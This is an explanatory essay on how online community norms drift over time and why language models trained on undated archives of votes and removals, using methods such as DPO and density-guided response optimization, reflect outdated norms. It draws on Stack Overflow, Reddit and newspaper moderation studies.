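# Norm drift in online communities and models aligned on old archives

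## Online norms, acceptance signals and how a trained model goes out of date

Norm drift is change over time in what a community accepts. Forums, question-and-answer sites and newspaper comment sections all have community norms, which are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what members may say and how. Their archives show which posts members upvoted, answered, kept or removed. Developers can train a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate new text) on those records so that its replies fit in. The replies of such an archive-trained model reflect what the community accepted in the past. If the norms have changed since then, the model will still follow the old ones.

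On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, a comic strip posted as an answer went from welcome to removable in about three years. In the site's early years, a question about people's favourite programmer cartoon drew comic strips as replies. The site's guide (Stack Overflow, 2009) allowed occasional fun questions loosely about programming, so long as they did not overrun the site. The cartoon question went on to collect more than a million views. But in January 2012, Stack Overflow's *The Trouble With Popularity* (2012) listed it among the posts that threatened to drown out everything else, and defended moderators who delete such entertainment. Two months later, in Stack Overflow's *SE Podcast #32* (2012), staff discussed a moderator's purge of old, popular questions that no longer met the site's standards, and co-founder Joel Spolsky said that a new "what's your favorite"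 question would get closed "in a second".

Stack Overflow (2026) partly reversed course on 19 February 2026, when it opened opinion-based questions to all users as an experiment after years of presenting itself as the place for a single right answer. The announcement covers recommendations, insights and peer perspectives but doesn't mention jokes, so the comic strip is probably still unwelcome. A model that learned from the closures of the 2010s would now be too strict about opinions, but training it on posts from 2009 instead would make it too lenient about cartoons.

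### Rules, enforcement and habits of language

Community norms include written rules, the unwritten standards that voters and moderators enforce, and habits of language. These can change at different speeds.

Written rules change on a particular day, usually with an announcement, as in the 2026 experiment, but enforcement can shift while the text stays the same. Under the 2009 procedure, closing a question took five votes from members with at least 3,000 points of reputation (the site's score for well-received contributions), or a single moderator's vote. The standard in practice therefore depended on what those people were willing to vote for, and it could tighten simply because they had grown less patient. The 2012 purge began when one moderator decided to clean up, but attitudes had already hardened in public. The 2009 guidelines explicitly allowed programming problems with several possible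 answers, where the "correct" one was subjective. Two years later, Stack Overflow (2011) published an essay with the advice "Too subjective? Take it to Quora. Too fun? Take it to Facebook."

Language changes even less formally, since nobody votes on what words mean. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comment moderation at a German newspaper, gives the English examples "wicked" and "sick", which were once plainly negative and can now be praise.

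Members or management can change an online community's norms. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2015) cites Twitter, where users invented the "RT" convention for passing on a message and the company later built a button for it. It also cites Digg, a link-sharing site whose owners imposed a redesign that abruptly changed how people behaved. New arrivals can also change norms, as when AOL's subscribers gained access to Usenet, an older network of discussion groups.

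A rule page records a rule's text and date, but not how strictly anyone applied it. Votes and removals show how rules were enforced, but seldom why. When a phrase disappears from posts, members may have come to disapprove of it, or they may just have stopped discussing the topic.

### What an archive records and what it leaves out

An acceptance signal is a recorded reaction that developers take as a sign that a post fitted the norms. The usual signals are upvotes, replies and not being removed by moderators. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, build a training method on such signals. The method treats a reply as more acceptable the closer it is to replies the community has already accepted. They assume that posts that fit the norms tend to stay up and draw engagement, while others are ignored, downvoted or removed.

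The premise is reasonable as a description of averages, but the record behind it has large gaps, several of which directly concern time.

Votes often lack dates. Barbosa and colleagues worked with 1.17 billion Reddit comments and 114 million submissions from October 2007 to December 2014. They also wanted to study voting but could not, because Reddit's public data interface gave only the total for each post, not who voted or when. A high score on an old answer may come entirely from people who voted in its first month and would vote differently today.

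Ordinary users can't see deleted questions on Stack Overflow. Under the 2009 rules, only moderators and members with 10,000 reputation points could. Anyone who collects a site's public pages therefore gets many examples of what the community kept and hardly any of what it removed. Justen and colleagues had a better source, a newspaper whose staff checked every comment before publication and shared the rejected ones too. Of 256,173 comments, the staff had rejected 16,850, or about 6.6%.

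Some posts stay online even though the community would no longer accept them. Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for Stack Overflow's network, describes a "historical lock" that moderators apply to questions that were once very popular but are now off-topic. A locked question stays up with a notice, and nobody can vote on it, answer it or flag it. It keeps its old score, apart from occasional corrections for invalid votes. Readers who see the notice know not to imitate the post, but in a training set that keeps only the text and the score, it would look like a good example.

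An archive without individual votes holds almost no trace of silent readers, but it still gives full weight to members who have left. By the end of 2014, about 16.2 million Reddit accounts had posted or commented at least once, but only some 2.7 million did so in December of that year. Barbosa and colleagues grouped users by the year they joined and found that those who joined earlier wrote more and longer comments. Average comment length across the site fell over the years because the mix of people changed. Within each year's group, the users who stayed wrote steadily longer comments after an initial drop. Similarly, an apparent change in norms in a pooled archive may be a change in who is applying them.

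Even a complete record would show acceptance, which is weaker than endorsement. Gerard and Volkova say this of their own method. They treat acceptance as a description of practice, not as consent, because what persists in a community depends on the platform's design, who holds power there, and who has the time and inclination to take part. The cartoon question, for example, had excellent votes and views, but the moderators thought it was bad for the site. *The Trouble With Popularity* quotes a Reddit user's explanation that joke images take a second to digest, so they collect upvotes faster than discussions that need thought. The moderators of that Reddit forum agreed that such posts drew many upvotes but said that "it is not what we want this community to be". A model trained on the upvotes alone would have learned to produce the material that the moderators were about to restrict.

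### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Developers often turn reactions into training material by building preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Gerard and Volkova use, contains pairs from Reddit threads. Each entry includes the conversation so far and two replies, and members' votes decide which reply is preferred.

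Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used way of training on such pairs. It rests on an assumption about where preferences come from, the Bradley–Terry model. Every reply $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, a number for how good people find it, and the chance that people prefer $a$ to another reply $a'$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big)$$

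Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give one half.

Earlier methods train a separate model to estimate $r$, and then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from its starting point. DPO skips the separate model. As Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, set out the derivation, a language model $\pi$ that strikes the best balance between reward and closeness to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfies

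$$r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_{(x,a,a') \in \mathcal{D}} -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid x)}\right)$$

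The symbols are:

- $\mathcal{D}$, the set of preference pairs
- $x$, the prompt; $a$, the preferred reply; $a'$, the other reply
- $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability that the model in training gives to reply $a$ after prompt $x$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)$, the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training
- $\tau$, a positive constant that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference (many papers write $\beta$)

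Training adjusts $\pi$ to make the sum small. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. A pair's contribution falls as the model makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its updates.

The formula has no term for time, so a preference pair from 2012 has the same weight in the sum as one from 2026. Son and colleagues point out that DPO therefore assumes preferences are fixed, and that it treats a real change in preferences as noise in the labels.

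Suppose an archive contains many comparisons of the same two replies to the same prompt, one jokey and one sober. Older voters preferred the joke in $n_{\text{old}}$ pairs, and recent voters preferred the sober reply in $n_{\text{new}}$ pairs. The loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the joke equals $n_{\text{old}}/(n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}})$. With nine old pairs for every new one, that probability is 90%. The model therefore favors whichever reply won more pairs in the archive, regardless of how old those pairs are.

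Most of the material on Stack Overflow is very old. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that users asked 207,000 new questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026. The article attributes the decline to AI coding assistants and the site's strict moderation. These figures count questions rather than preference pairs, but few new pairs can be built without new questions. An archive that weights all posts equally, whatever their year, is in effect a record of the 2010s, and when the 2026 experiment with opinion-based questions began, the site was producing very little new material that could reflect the change.

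### Real drift and virtual drift

Two different things can change between the day a model finishes training and the day someone uses it. Researchers who study changing data write $p(\text{post}, \text{accepted})$ for the joint distribution of posts and decisions, and speak of concept drift when that distribution differs between two dates. It splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{post}, \text{accepted}) = p(\text{accepted} \mid \text{post}) \times p(\text{post})$$

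Real drift is a change in $p(\text{accepted} \mid \text{post})$, so the same post in the same context would now get a different judgement. The comic strip on Stack Overflow is an example. Justen and colleagues mention others from comment moderation, such as a new regulation on hate speech or a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments.

Virtual drift is a change in $p(\text{post})$ while the standard for judging posts stays the same. In early 2020, readers of the German newspaper began writing about the coronavirus and quarantine, which its comments had rarely mentioned before. An insult aimed at a virologist broke the same rule as one aimed at a footballer, though its target was new. Justen and colleagues expect virtual drift to be the more common kind in comment moderation, because the language and targets of abuse keep changing.

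Both real and virtual drift can make a model less accurate. After real drift, the model misjudges posts like those it was trained on. After virtual drift, it has to extrapolate to posts unlike its training data. Only real drift is a change in the norm, but a drop in accuracy on new data could come from either kind. Telling them apart requires comparing judgements of the same post made at different dates.

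When a word changes its meaning, it is hard to say whether norms or language have changed. If moderators once removed "that's sick" as an insult and now leave it up as a compliment, they judge the same words differently, although the rule against insults has not changed. How readers understand a word is arguably part of a post's context, and if so, this counts as a change of language.

The newspaper study tests a classifier, a model that sorts other people's comments into acceptable and unacceptable. With some adjustment, the definitions of virtual and real drift also apply to a model that writes replies. For that model, virtual drift comes mainly from the prompts, since users ask about new things, and real drift appears as a change in which of two replies members prefer. When the model is out of date, it posts new material in the old manner, rather than making bad decisions about what others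 wrote, as an outdated classifier does.

### Time split and random split

The standard way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and score the model on the part set aside. This random split hides ageing because the training and test examples come from the same period. A model tested on comments from March 2020 has already trained on other comments from that month, which reflect the same news, slang and moderators' attitudes. Once deployed, a model handles only posts written after its training data. A time split reproduces this by training on earlier data and scoring only on later data.

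Suppose a forum accepted every joke reply until a certain day and removed every one after it, and 80% of the joke replies in its archive date from before that day. A model that ignores dates learns to predict that joke replies will be accepted. It is right about 80% of the time under a random split, but always wrong under a time split that trains it on replies from before the change and tests it on later ones.

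Justen and colleagues designed their comparison so that little besides the training period could explain a difference between the two models. They tested both models on the same comments, taken from the last eight months of the data, November 2019 to June 2020. One model was trained only on comments from the preceding year, while the control was trained on comments from the whole twenty months, as in a random split. The two training sets were the same size, and neither contained any test comments. Some months are harder than others, but because the test was the same for both models, a hard month lowered both scores.

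Archives of votes are harder to split cleanly by date. The newspaper's decisions came before publication, so each belongs to a known moment, but a forum score is a running total. If a developer downloads an archive in 2026 and trains only on posts from before 2013, the scores on those posts still include votes cast up to 2026, so the data partly reflects later judgement.

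## Aligning a model on what a community accepted

Training a model on a forum's votes helps it fit in there more than naming the forum in the prompt does. Using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models separate comments in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model released in 2024, reached 0.62 at best, even when the prompt described the subreddit and included the comment above the one being judged. ModernBERT, a far smaller model, averaged 0.74 after training on each subreddit's own votes.

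Part of that gap may come from when the models' training text was written. All the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so ModernBERT was trained and tested on the same period. GPT-4o presumably learned about these subreddits from text written over many years, so what it learned about the comments r/science rewards could be accurate for 2023 but wrong for 2016.

*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) found a related weakness in newer models. The study prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to comment on pandemic news as members of 207 subreddits had in 2020. Adding the subreddit's name brought the simulated comments closer to each community's general attitude, but it helped little in predicting the community's attitude to individual articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the real attitude 63% of the time without the name and 62% with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from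 59% to 63%.

### From accepted replies to a trained model

Gerard and Volkova's density-guided response optimization (DGRO) needs no record of which of two replies members preferred. It works out preferences from where the accepted replies cluster:

1. An encoder turns every past context and every accepted reply into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Gerard and Volkova use a ready-made encoder and leave it unchanged.
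2. For a new prompt, the program finds the 150 past contexts closest to it and collects the replies that the community accepted there.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies crowd around it. This score is the acceptance density.
4. It compares two candidates and marks the one with the higher score as preferred, which makes a preference pair.
5. The developer trains the language model on these pairs with DPO, as if members had voted on them.

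The score in step 3 is a kernel density estimate, a standard statistical tool for measuring how crowded a region is. In its basic form, it is an average over the neighbouring replies:

$$\hat{\rho}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} K\big(\lVert e(a) - e(a_i) \rVert\big)$$

The symbols are:

- $x$, the prompt, and $a$, the candidate reply
- $e(a)$, the point that the encoder assigns to reply $a$
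- $N_k(x)$, the accepted replies $a_i$ from the $k$ contexts most similar to $x$, with $k = 150$
- $K$, the kernel, a function that is largest at distance zero and shrinks as the distance grows; a common choice is the bell curve $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks

Each neighbouring reply adds to the candidate's score, and closer ones add more. Suppose someone asks a baking forum why a cake collapsed, and most accepted replies to similar questions name a likely cause and a fix. A candidate that does the same is close to many of those replies and scores high. A reply about the history of sponge cake is far from all of them, so its score is close to zero.

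### How well density predicts votes

Gerard and Volkova first tried the density score on the reply pairs of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They hid the votes from the method and counted how often the reply with the higher density also had more votes. The table shows the share of pairs that each approach got right in seven subreddits, where guessing would give 0.50. They included the supervised reward model, which was trained on pairs with the votes visible, as an upper bound.

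| Subreddit | Density, similar contexts | Density, 1,000 random replies | Supervised reward model | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 164 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 395 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1,987 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 188 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1,836 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1,544 |
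| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 2,563 |

Density carries information about votes, and more of it when the replies come from similar contexts. But the two best results rest on a few hundred pairs, and the largest test, on r/askculinary, gave the worst result. Using two other encoders changed the accuracy by no more than 0.02 in any subreddit, so the choice of encoder doesn't explain the spread in results.

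According to Stanford's description of the dataset, every reply behind these scores had at least one net upvote, so even the reply that lost a comparison had some approval. "Accepted" is therefore a low standard here, and the method has to find the better of two replies that both met it.

Accuracy rose with the strength of agreement, which Gerard and Volkova measured as the ratio of the winning reply's score to the losing reply's. Across all seven subreddits, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.48 (1 would mean that they always rise together). Within individual subreddits, the correlation was statistically significant in four of the seven and strongest in r/asksciencefiction, at 0.90. Gerard and Volkova argue that a score that merely favoured certain kinds of reply would not become more accurate as members agreed more. The argument is fair, but the pattern also means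 that the method is least reliable when votes are divided, as they are likely to be while a community's norms are changing.

They then used density to build preference pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on them with DPO. This recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy that Pythia reached when trained on the real votes. Four other base models came within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia.

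### Eating-disorder and conflict communities

The method is meant for communities where asking members to rate replies would be too costly or ethically doubtful. Gerard and Volkova therefore applied it to eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and to groups on the Russian social network VKontakte (VK) that document ongoing conflicts. They used whatever signals of acceptance each platform offered, such as upvotes, replies, retweets or likes.

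Three commercial language models judged which of two replies was more relevant and more authentic, with the community's real reply for reference. DGRO's replies won 72% to 81% of comparisons against an off-the-shelf model, 60% to 66% against a model that saw examples from the community in its prompt, and 54% to 58% against a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the community's replies.

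The comparison with fine-tuning matters most because fine-tuning uses the same archive without the density step. For the Reddit eating-disorder communities, the paper reports DGRO's win rate over fine-tuning as 58.8% in the text but 53.8% in the results table, both with a margin of 3.1 points. If the table is right, that advantage is barely distinguishable from an even split. The density step seems to add a little to fine-tuning, while most of the gain over an off-the-shelf model comes simply from training on the community's text.

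An appendix to the paper compares the judges with human experts. Three experts per community rated 50 examples each, and the judges matched the expert majority 78% of the time. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They compared a model's reply with a real member's, so their ratings support the judges' reliability but don't test DGRO's lead over fine-tuning.

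### No test on later posts

Gerard and Volkova report no time split for any of these experiments. In the Reddit data, Stanford assigned 90% of each subreddit's posts to training and 5% each to validation and testing. No post appears in more than one part, but posts from the same year can appear in both training and testing. A time split was possible because every comment has a timestamp, but Stanford used the timestamps only to correct for visibility. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a comment counts as preferred only if it scored higher despite arriving later.

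In the eating-disorder and VK tests, the judges used a real reply from the archive as their reference. If that reply used a style that members had since abandoned, a model that copied the style would have looked authentic.

The paper recommends DGRO for stable communities with established norms and enough posts to estimate density, and says that small, polarized or rapidly changing communities still need explicit human supervision. It also recommends monitoring for drift after deployment. This is sensible advice, but a developer who follows it needs to know how stable a community must be, which can't be determined from the experiments.

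Another appendix has a map of 1,000 replies from the eating-disorder forums. On it, DGRO's replies mix with the real ones more evenly than the other models' replies do. The map shows all the real replies in the same grey, whatever their date, and Gerard and Volkova offer it only as an illustration.

Their example of a failure is more informative about change. A member had written that many people were getting semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix it themselves, and that this was not necessarily unsafe. A real reply warned that nobody knew where the ingredients came from. Given two machine-written candidates, the method ranked a definition of the keto diet above a confused reply that at least mentioned the drug and the pharmacies. Gerard and Volkova explain that both candidates lay far from any accepted reply, where density estimates are mostly noise. A new topic could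 easily put the method in the same position until the archive contains enough replies about it. The method would then fail under virtual drift, even though the community's standards had not changed.

### How long old replies outweigh new ones

Real drift causes the opposite problem, because the archive then has plenty of nearby replies and most of them follow the old norm. Suppose that, for some common kind of question, the archive holds $N$ accepted replies in an old style, all at one point in the encoder's space, and $n$ in a new style, all at another point a distance $d$ away. The community now accepts only the new style. A candidate gets $K(0)$ from each reply in its own style and the smaller amount $K(d)$ from each reply in the other. If every reply has equal weight, the difference between the two scores is

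$$\hat{\rho}_{\text{new}} - \hat{\rho}_{\text{old}} = \frac{n - N}{n + N}\,\big(K(0) - K(d)\big)$$

Since $K(0)$ is larger than $K(d)$, the new style scores higher only when $n$ is greater than $N$. A different kernel or encoder would change how far apart the scores are, but not which style scores higher.

Suppose the archive covers 120 months, with the same number of replies each month, and the norm then changes overnight. After one year, 12 of the 132 months of replies, or 9%, are in the new style. After five years, a third are. The two styles are equally common after ten years, so the method needs more than ten years of new posts before it favors the style the community has wanted since the change. Looking only at the 150 nearest contexts doesn't help on average, because the program picks them by similarity, not date. Five years after the change, about 50 of the 150 would come from the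 new period.

Turning densities into pairs makes the lag worse. When DPO trains directly on votes, a minority of recent votes weakens the model's preference for the old style, but the density step discards that minority. Nine years after the change, 47% of the replies are in the new style, yet every pair that compares the two styles still marks the old one as preferred.

The delay also depends on how busy the community is after the change. If monthly volume doubles, the new style catches up in 60 months, and if it halves, in 240. On a site such as Stack Overflow, where people now post very few new questions, the new style might never catch up.

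Real archives are less uniform than this, and some of the differences help the model adapt. A new norm may come with new subjects, in which case the nearest contexts will mostly be recent ones and the model will adapt sooner. If moderators delete old replies that break the new rule, a fresh copy of the archive will have a smaller $N$. Gerard and Volkova also found that in five of the seven subreddits, the method reached 95% of its best accuracy with 250 training pairs or fewer, though r/askhistorians needed 1,450. Many communities could therefore probably drop or discount their older posts and still have enough training data.

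### Other models trained on undated pools

Like DGRO, *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) weights old and new posts equally. It used GPT-4o to read a community's posts and write questions with the answers that the community would give. The posts came from five political and three diet subreddits between January 2019 and December 2022, excluding any that their authors or moderators had deleted. For each topic, GPT-4o received 50 randomly chosen posts per community and wrote one answer for each community. A batch about abortion could contain posts from 2019 alongside posts written after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, with no indication of which were which.

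He and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on these answers and tested it on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written. The trained model averaged 60.2% on politics and 69.2% on diet. The same model without this training, told only the subreddit's name, scored 61.6% and 65.8%. They split the data at random and, in a second test, by topic, but never by date.

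Naming the subreddit sometimes beat training. They suggest this may be because polarized or practical communities keep the same outlook for years, so a model's older knowledge of them still holds. The evidence is very thin, because in the three cases they point to, the untrained model was ahead of the trained one by a percentage point or less. Elsewhere in the paper, they blame outdated knowledge for cases where adding the name made a trained model worse. Each explanation could be right for different communities, but only a test on later posts could show which ones.

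Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained Llama 3 on the tweets themselves, without rewriting them. They took up to 10,000 tweets from each of six communities concerned with dieting and body image, all from October 2022 to March 2023. An expert judged the trained model's tweets the better match in 248 of 300 comparisons with tweets from a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. Six months of tweets are much less likely to mix old and new norms than four years of posts. However, Chu and colleagues kept the tweets to which BERTweet, a language model from 2020, gave the highest probability. This removes garbled text, but probably also some of the newest slang. They warn that language, topics and sentiment shift over time and that the model could be misaligned with a community's current discussions.

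*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) instead puts several years' posts into the prompt. It covers 6,919 subreddits from December 2020 to September 2025 and describes each one to the model partly through a summary of its 50 most upvoted posts. The best of 17 models picked the community's preferred reply from about four options 40% of the time. A summary of top posts can easily mix a subreddit's habits from 2021 with those from 2025, and the score doesn't show how many errors come from that.

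One of these projects, *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), does label each preference with the community it came from. It built more than a million preference pairs from the votes of 187 subreddits and put the subreddit's name in front of each prompt during DPO training, so that a single model could learn that r/Conservative and r/askliberal want different answers to the same question. Adding the name raised reward-model accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% in subreddits about gender and sexuality and from 63.4% to 64.2% in political ones, but by only 0.1 points in science. Like Stanford, *ComPO* used each comment's posting time to decide which of two comments had won, but it did not include the date in the model's input. If a subreddit has changed its mind over the years, its older and newer votes contradict each other under the same name, and the model cannot tell them apart.

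## What archived rule pages show about the pace of change

A model trained on undated votes goes wrong sooner in a community whose norms change quickly. Written rules are the easiest norms to date, because web archives often hold old copies of the pages that list them. In 2010, the only rule visible on r/sports was not to downvote opinions you disagreed with. By 2024, r/politics had a long list of rules sorted into categories. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) use the two pages in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* to illustrate a general trend towards longer, more formal rulebooks, although the pages come from different subreddits.

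### Recovering old rules

Reddit's data interface returns only a subreddit's current rules, so researchers use the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, to find earlier versions. Van Koevering and colleagues downloaded up to one snapshot a week of each subreddit's front page. They extracted the text of the sidebar, which moderators can edit freely, and of the standardized rules panel that Reddit added later. After deleting fragments such as bare links, they split the text into separate rules at line breaks, numbers and full stops. Comparing consecutive snapshots shows which rules appeared or disappeared between them.

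Gaps between snapshots limit how precisely anyone can date a rule change. Fang, Yang and Zhu (2023), in *Shaping Online Dialogue*, looked for snapshots of 2,000 top subreddits from April 2018 to August 2019 and found none for 1,033 of them. The other 967 had a mean of 359 snapshots each and a median of 59. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, kept only subreddits with at least about one snapshot every six months between April 2018 and December 2023. For the remaining 5,225, they could date the start or end of a set of rules to within 17 days on average.

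The Wayback Machine saves popular pages more often, so these histories mostly describe large subreddits. Most small ones have no written rules to archive. In *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected rules directly from Reddit for 227,737 English-language subreddits. In November 2024, only 31.6% of them had any rules, compared with 96.4% of the largest 1%.

### Seven kinds of rulebook

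Van Koevering and colleagues collected 10,183 snapshots of 2,281 subreddits from January 2011 to July 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sorted the rules into 12 categories, such as harassment, spam and formatting. The researchers then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group the rulebooks by which kinds of rule tend to occur together. This produced seven types of rulebook, which they call governance regimes. The percentages in the table are the chances that a rulebook of each type contains a given kind of rule.

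| Regime | Typical rules |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | Few rules of any kind |
| Basic Civility | Harassment (88%), little else |
| Content Curation | Formatting (100%), off-topic posts (94%) |
| Safety & Non-Commercial | Advertising (100%), harassment (100%), off-topic posts (90%) |
| Broad Regulation | Wide coverage, including voting (56%), politics (51%) and hate speech (48%) |
| Strict Regulation | Enforcement (97%), spam (97%), formatting (93%), off-topic posts (91%) |
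| Other | Humorous or community-specific rules (100%) |

In each year from 2011 to 2013, 37% to 51% of the subreddits whose rules first appeared in the archive that year started as Minimalist. From 2016 onwards, subreddits new to the archive increasingly started with Basic Civility or Content Curation.

A smaller study, *Evolution of Rules in Reddit Communities* (Reddy and Chandrasekharan, 2023), traced the rules of 496 subreddits from their founding and found that at least half of the first additions came within a year of the subreddit's creation. The first rules were mostly about civility and relevance, and moderators kept adding bans on particular kinds of content over time. An archive that goes back to a subreddit's first year therefore probably contains posts of a kind that the moderators later banned. A related thesis, *Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities* (Reddy, 2023),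 found that in most groups of subreddits, moderators added fewer rules as the subreddits aged, but changes to existing rules followed no such clear pattern.

### How often rules change

Van Koevering and colleagues measured how much each category of rule changes with a ratio they call volatility:

$$V_k = \frac{\sum_{s,t} \lvert c_{s,t,k} - c_{s,t-1,k} \rvert}{\sum_{s,t} c_{s,t,k}}$$

The symbols are:

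- $k$, a category of rule, such as spam
- $s$, a subreddit, and $t$, a month with an archived snapshot
- $c_{s,t,k}$, the number of rules in category $k$ on the subreddit's page in that month

The numerator of the volatility measure adds up the changes in the number of rules from one snapshot to the next. The denominator adds up the rules present in every snapshot, so a subreddit with three spam rules in each of ten snapshots contributes 30. Volatility was lowest for rules on off-topic posts and harassment, at about 0.70 each. It was 0.82 for hate speech, 0.88 for political arguments and 1.08 for enforcement, which includes statements such as "Bans are enforced at moderators discretion". Van Koevering and colleagues conclude that communities struggle more with how to enforce rules than with what to regulate.

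They describe these as month-over-month changes, but volatility is almost certainly not a monthly rate. The data contain only about 4.5 snapshots per subreddit, so consecutive snapshots can be many months apart. Leibmann and colleagues found that the median subreddit had seven rules and that a subreddit's rules stayed exactly the same for 378 days on average. If 0.70 were a monthly rate, a subreddit with seven rules would instead see about five changes every month.

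Counting first appearances as changes could raise the figures further. Van Koevering and colleagues count a subreddit's first archived rulebook as newly created. If they treated individual rules the same way, a rule that never changed would still have a volatility of about 0.22 in a subreddit with 4.5 snapshots.

The ranking of categories is also uncertain. Claude's labels matched the majority of three human coders for 67% of a sample of rules. The coders also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 with one another, and Claude scored 0.62 with their majority. When moderators reword a rule, the model may put the new version in a different category, which makes it look as if one rule replaced another. This probably affects vague categories most, and enforcement may be one of them.

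The 378-day figure is a better guide to speed, though it is probably too low, because the study's start and end dates cut some periods short. Fang and colleagues found 948 rule changes in 17 months, or about one per subreddit, and 480 of their 967 subreddits had none. Their count leaves out changes that fell in gaps of more than 60 days. When moderators added rules of a given type, they added between one and two on average. Written rules in large subreddits therefore seem to change about once a year, usually by a few lines, so much of a typical page could stay the same for several years.

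### Growth and reversal

Van Koevering and colleagues looked for larger changes by comparing the categories of rules in consecutive snapshots. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the combined list that the two versions don't have in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two lists of categories, including repeats. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The researchers kept every event with a distance of at least 0.5, which gave 2,691 replacements of one rulebook by another, 1,522 first appearances and 504 complete removals.

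Many of the replacements may have been small, though they have been compared to constitutional reform. If moderators swap one of a page's two rules for a rule in another category, the old and new versions share one rule out of three. The distance is then 0.67, so the swap counts as a replacement. Replacements most often left a page with one more rule than before.

The paper's main claim is that Reddit has undergone "irreversible bureaucratization", but 41% of subreddits' switches were towards lighter regulation (796, compared with 1,160 towards heavier regulation). Similarly, the number of rules rose in 52% of replacements, stayed the same in about 8% and fell in 40%.

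The rules also did not return after a subreddit had loosened them. In the 25 moves from Strict to Broad Regulation, the share of subreddits with enforcement rules fell from 92% to 56% at the switch and later to about 25%. Some of the tightening was temporary too. In the 30 moves in the opposite direction, every subreddit had enforcement rules at the switch, but only 21% still had them six snapshots later. These samples are small, and some of the change at the switch is automatic because the regimes are defined by which rules they contain. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the word "irreversible". Rulebooks have tended to grow, but a developer can't assume that the newest norm is the strictest. Stack Overflow, for example, reopened opinion-based questions in 2026.

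Replacements removed 1.3 rules on average in 2018, but added rules in every other year except 2011. Reddit redesigned its site in May 2018, and Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that moderators dropped rules that didn't suit the new interface. The redesign may also have changed how pages displayed their rules, and therefore what the researchers' program counted as separate rules.

### Size, shared moderators and platform events

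To study why subreddits adopt rules, Van Koevering and colleagues paired each subreddit with every other one, month by month. They estimated the chance that the first would adopt a rule or regime that the second already had. Size was the most consistent predictor. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subreddit's active users was associated with 22% to 73% higher odds of adoption across the 19 rules and regimes.

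*Rule Development in Online Communities Amidst Growth and Generative AI*, which covers more than 5,000 subreddits over one year, instead found that rule changes were more closely related to how fast a community was growing than to its size. Both results can hold if large subreddits have often grown quickly. The second is more useful to a developer, who can treat growth as a warning that new rules are likely.

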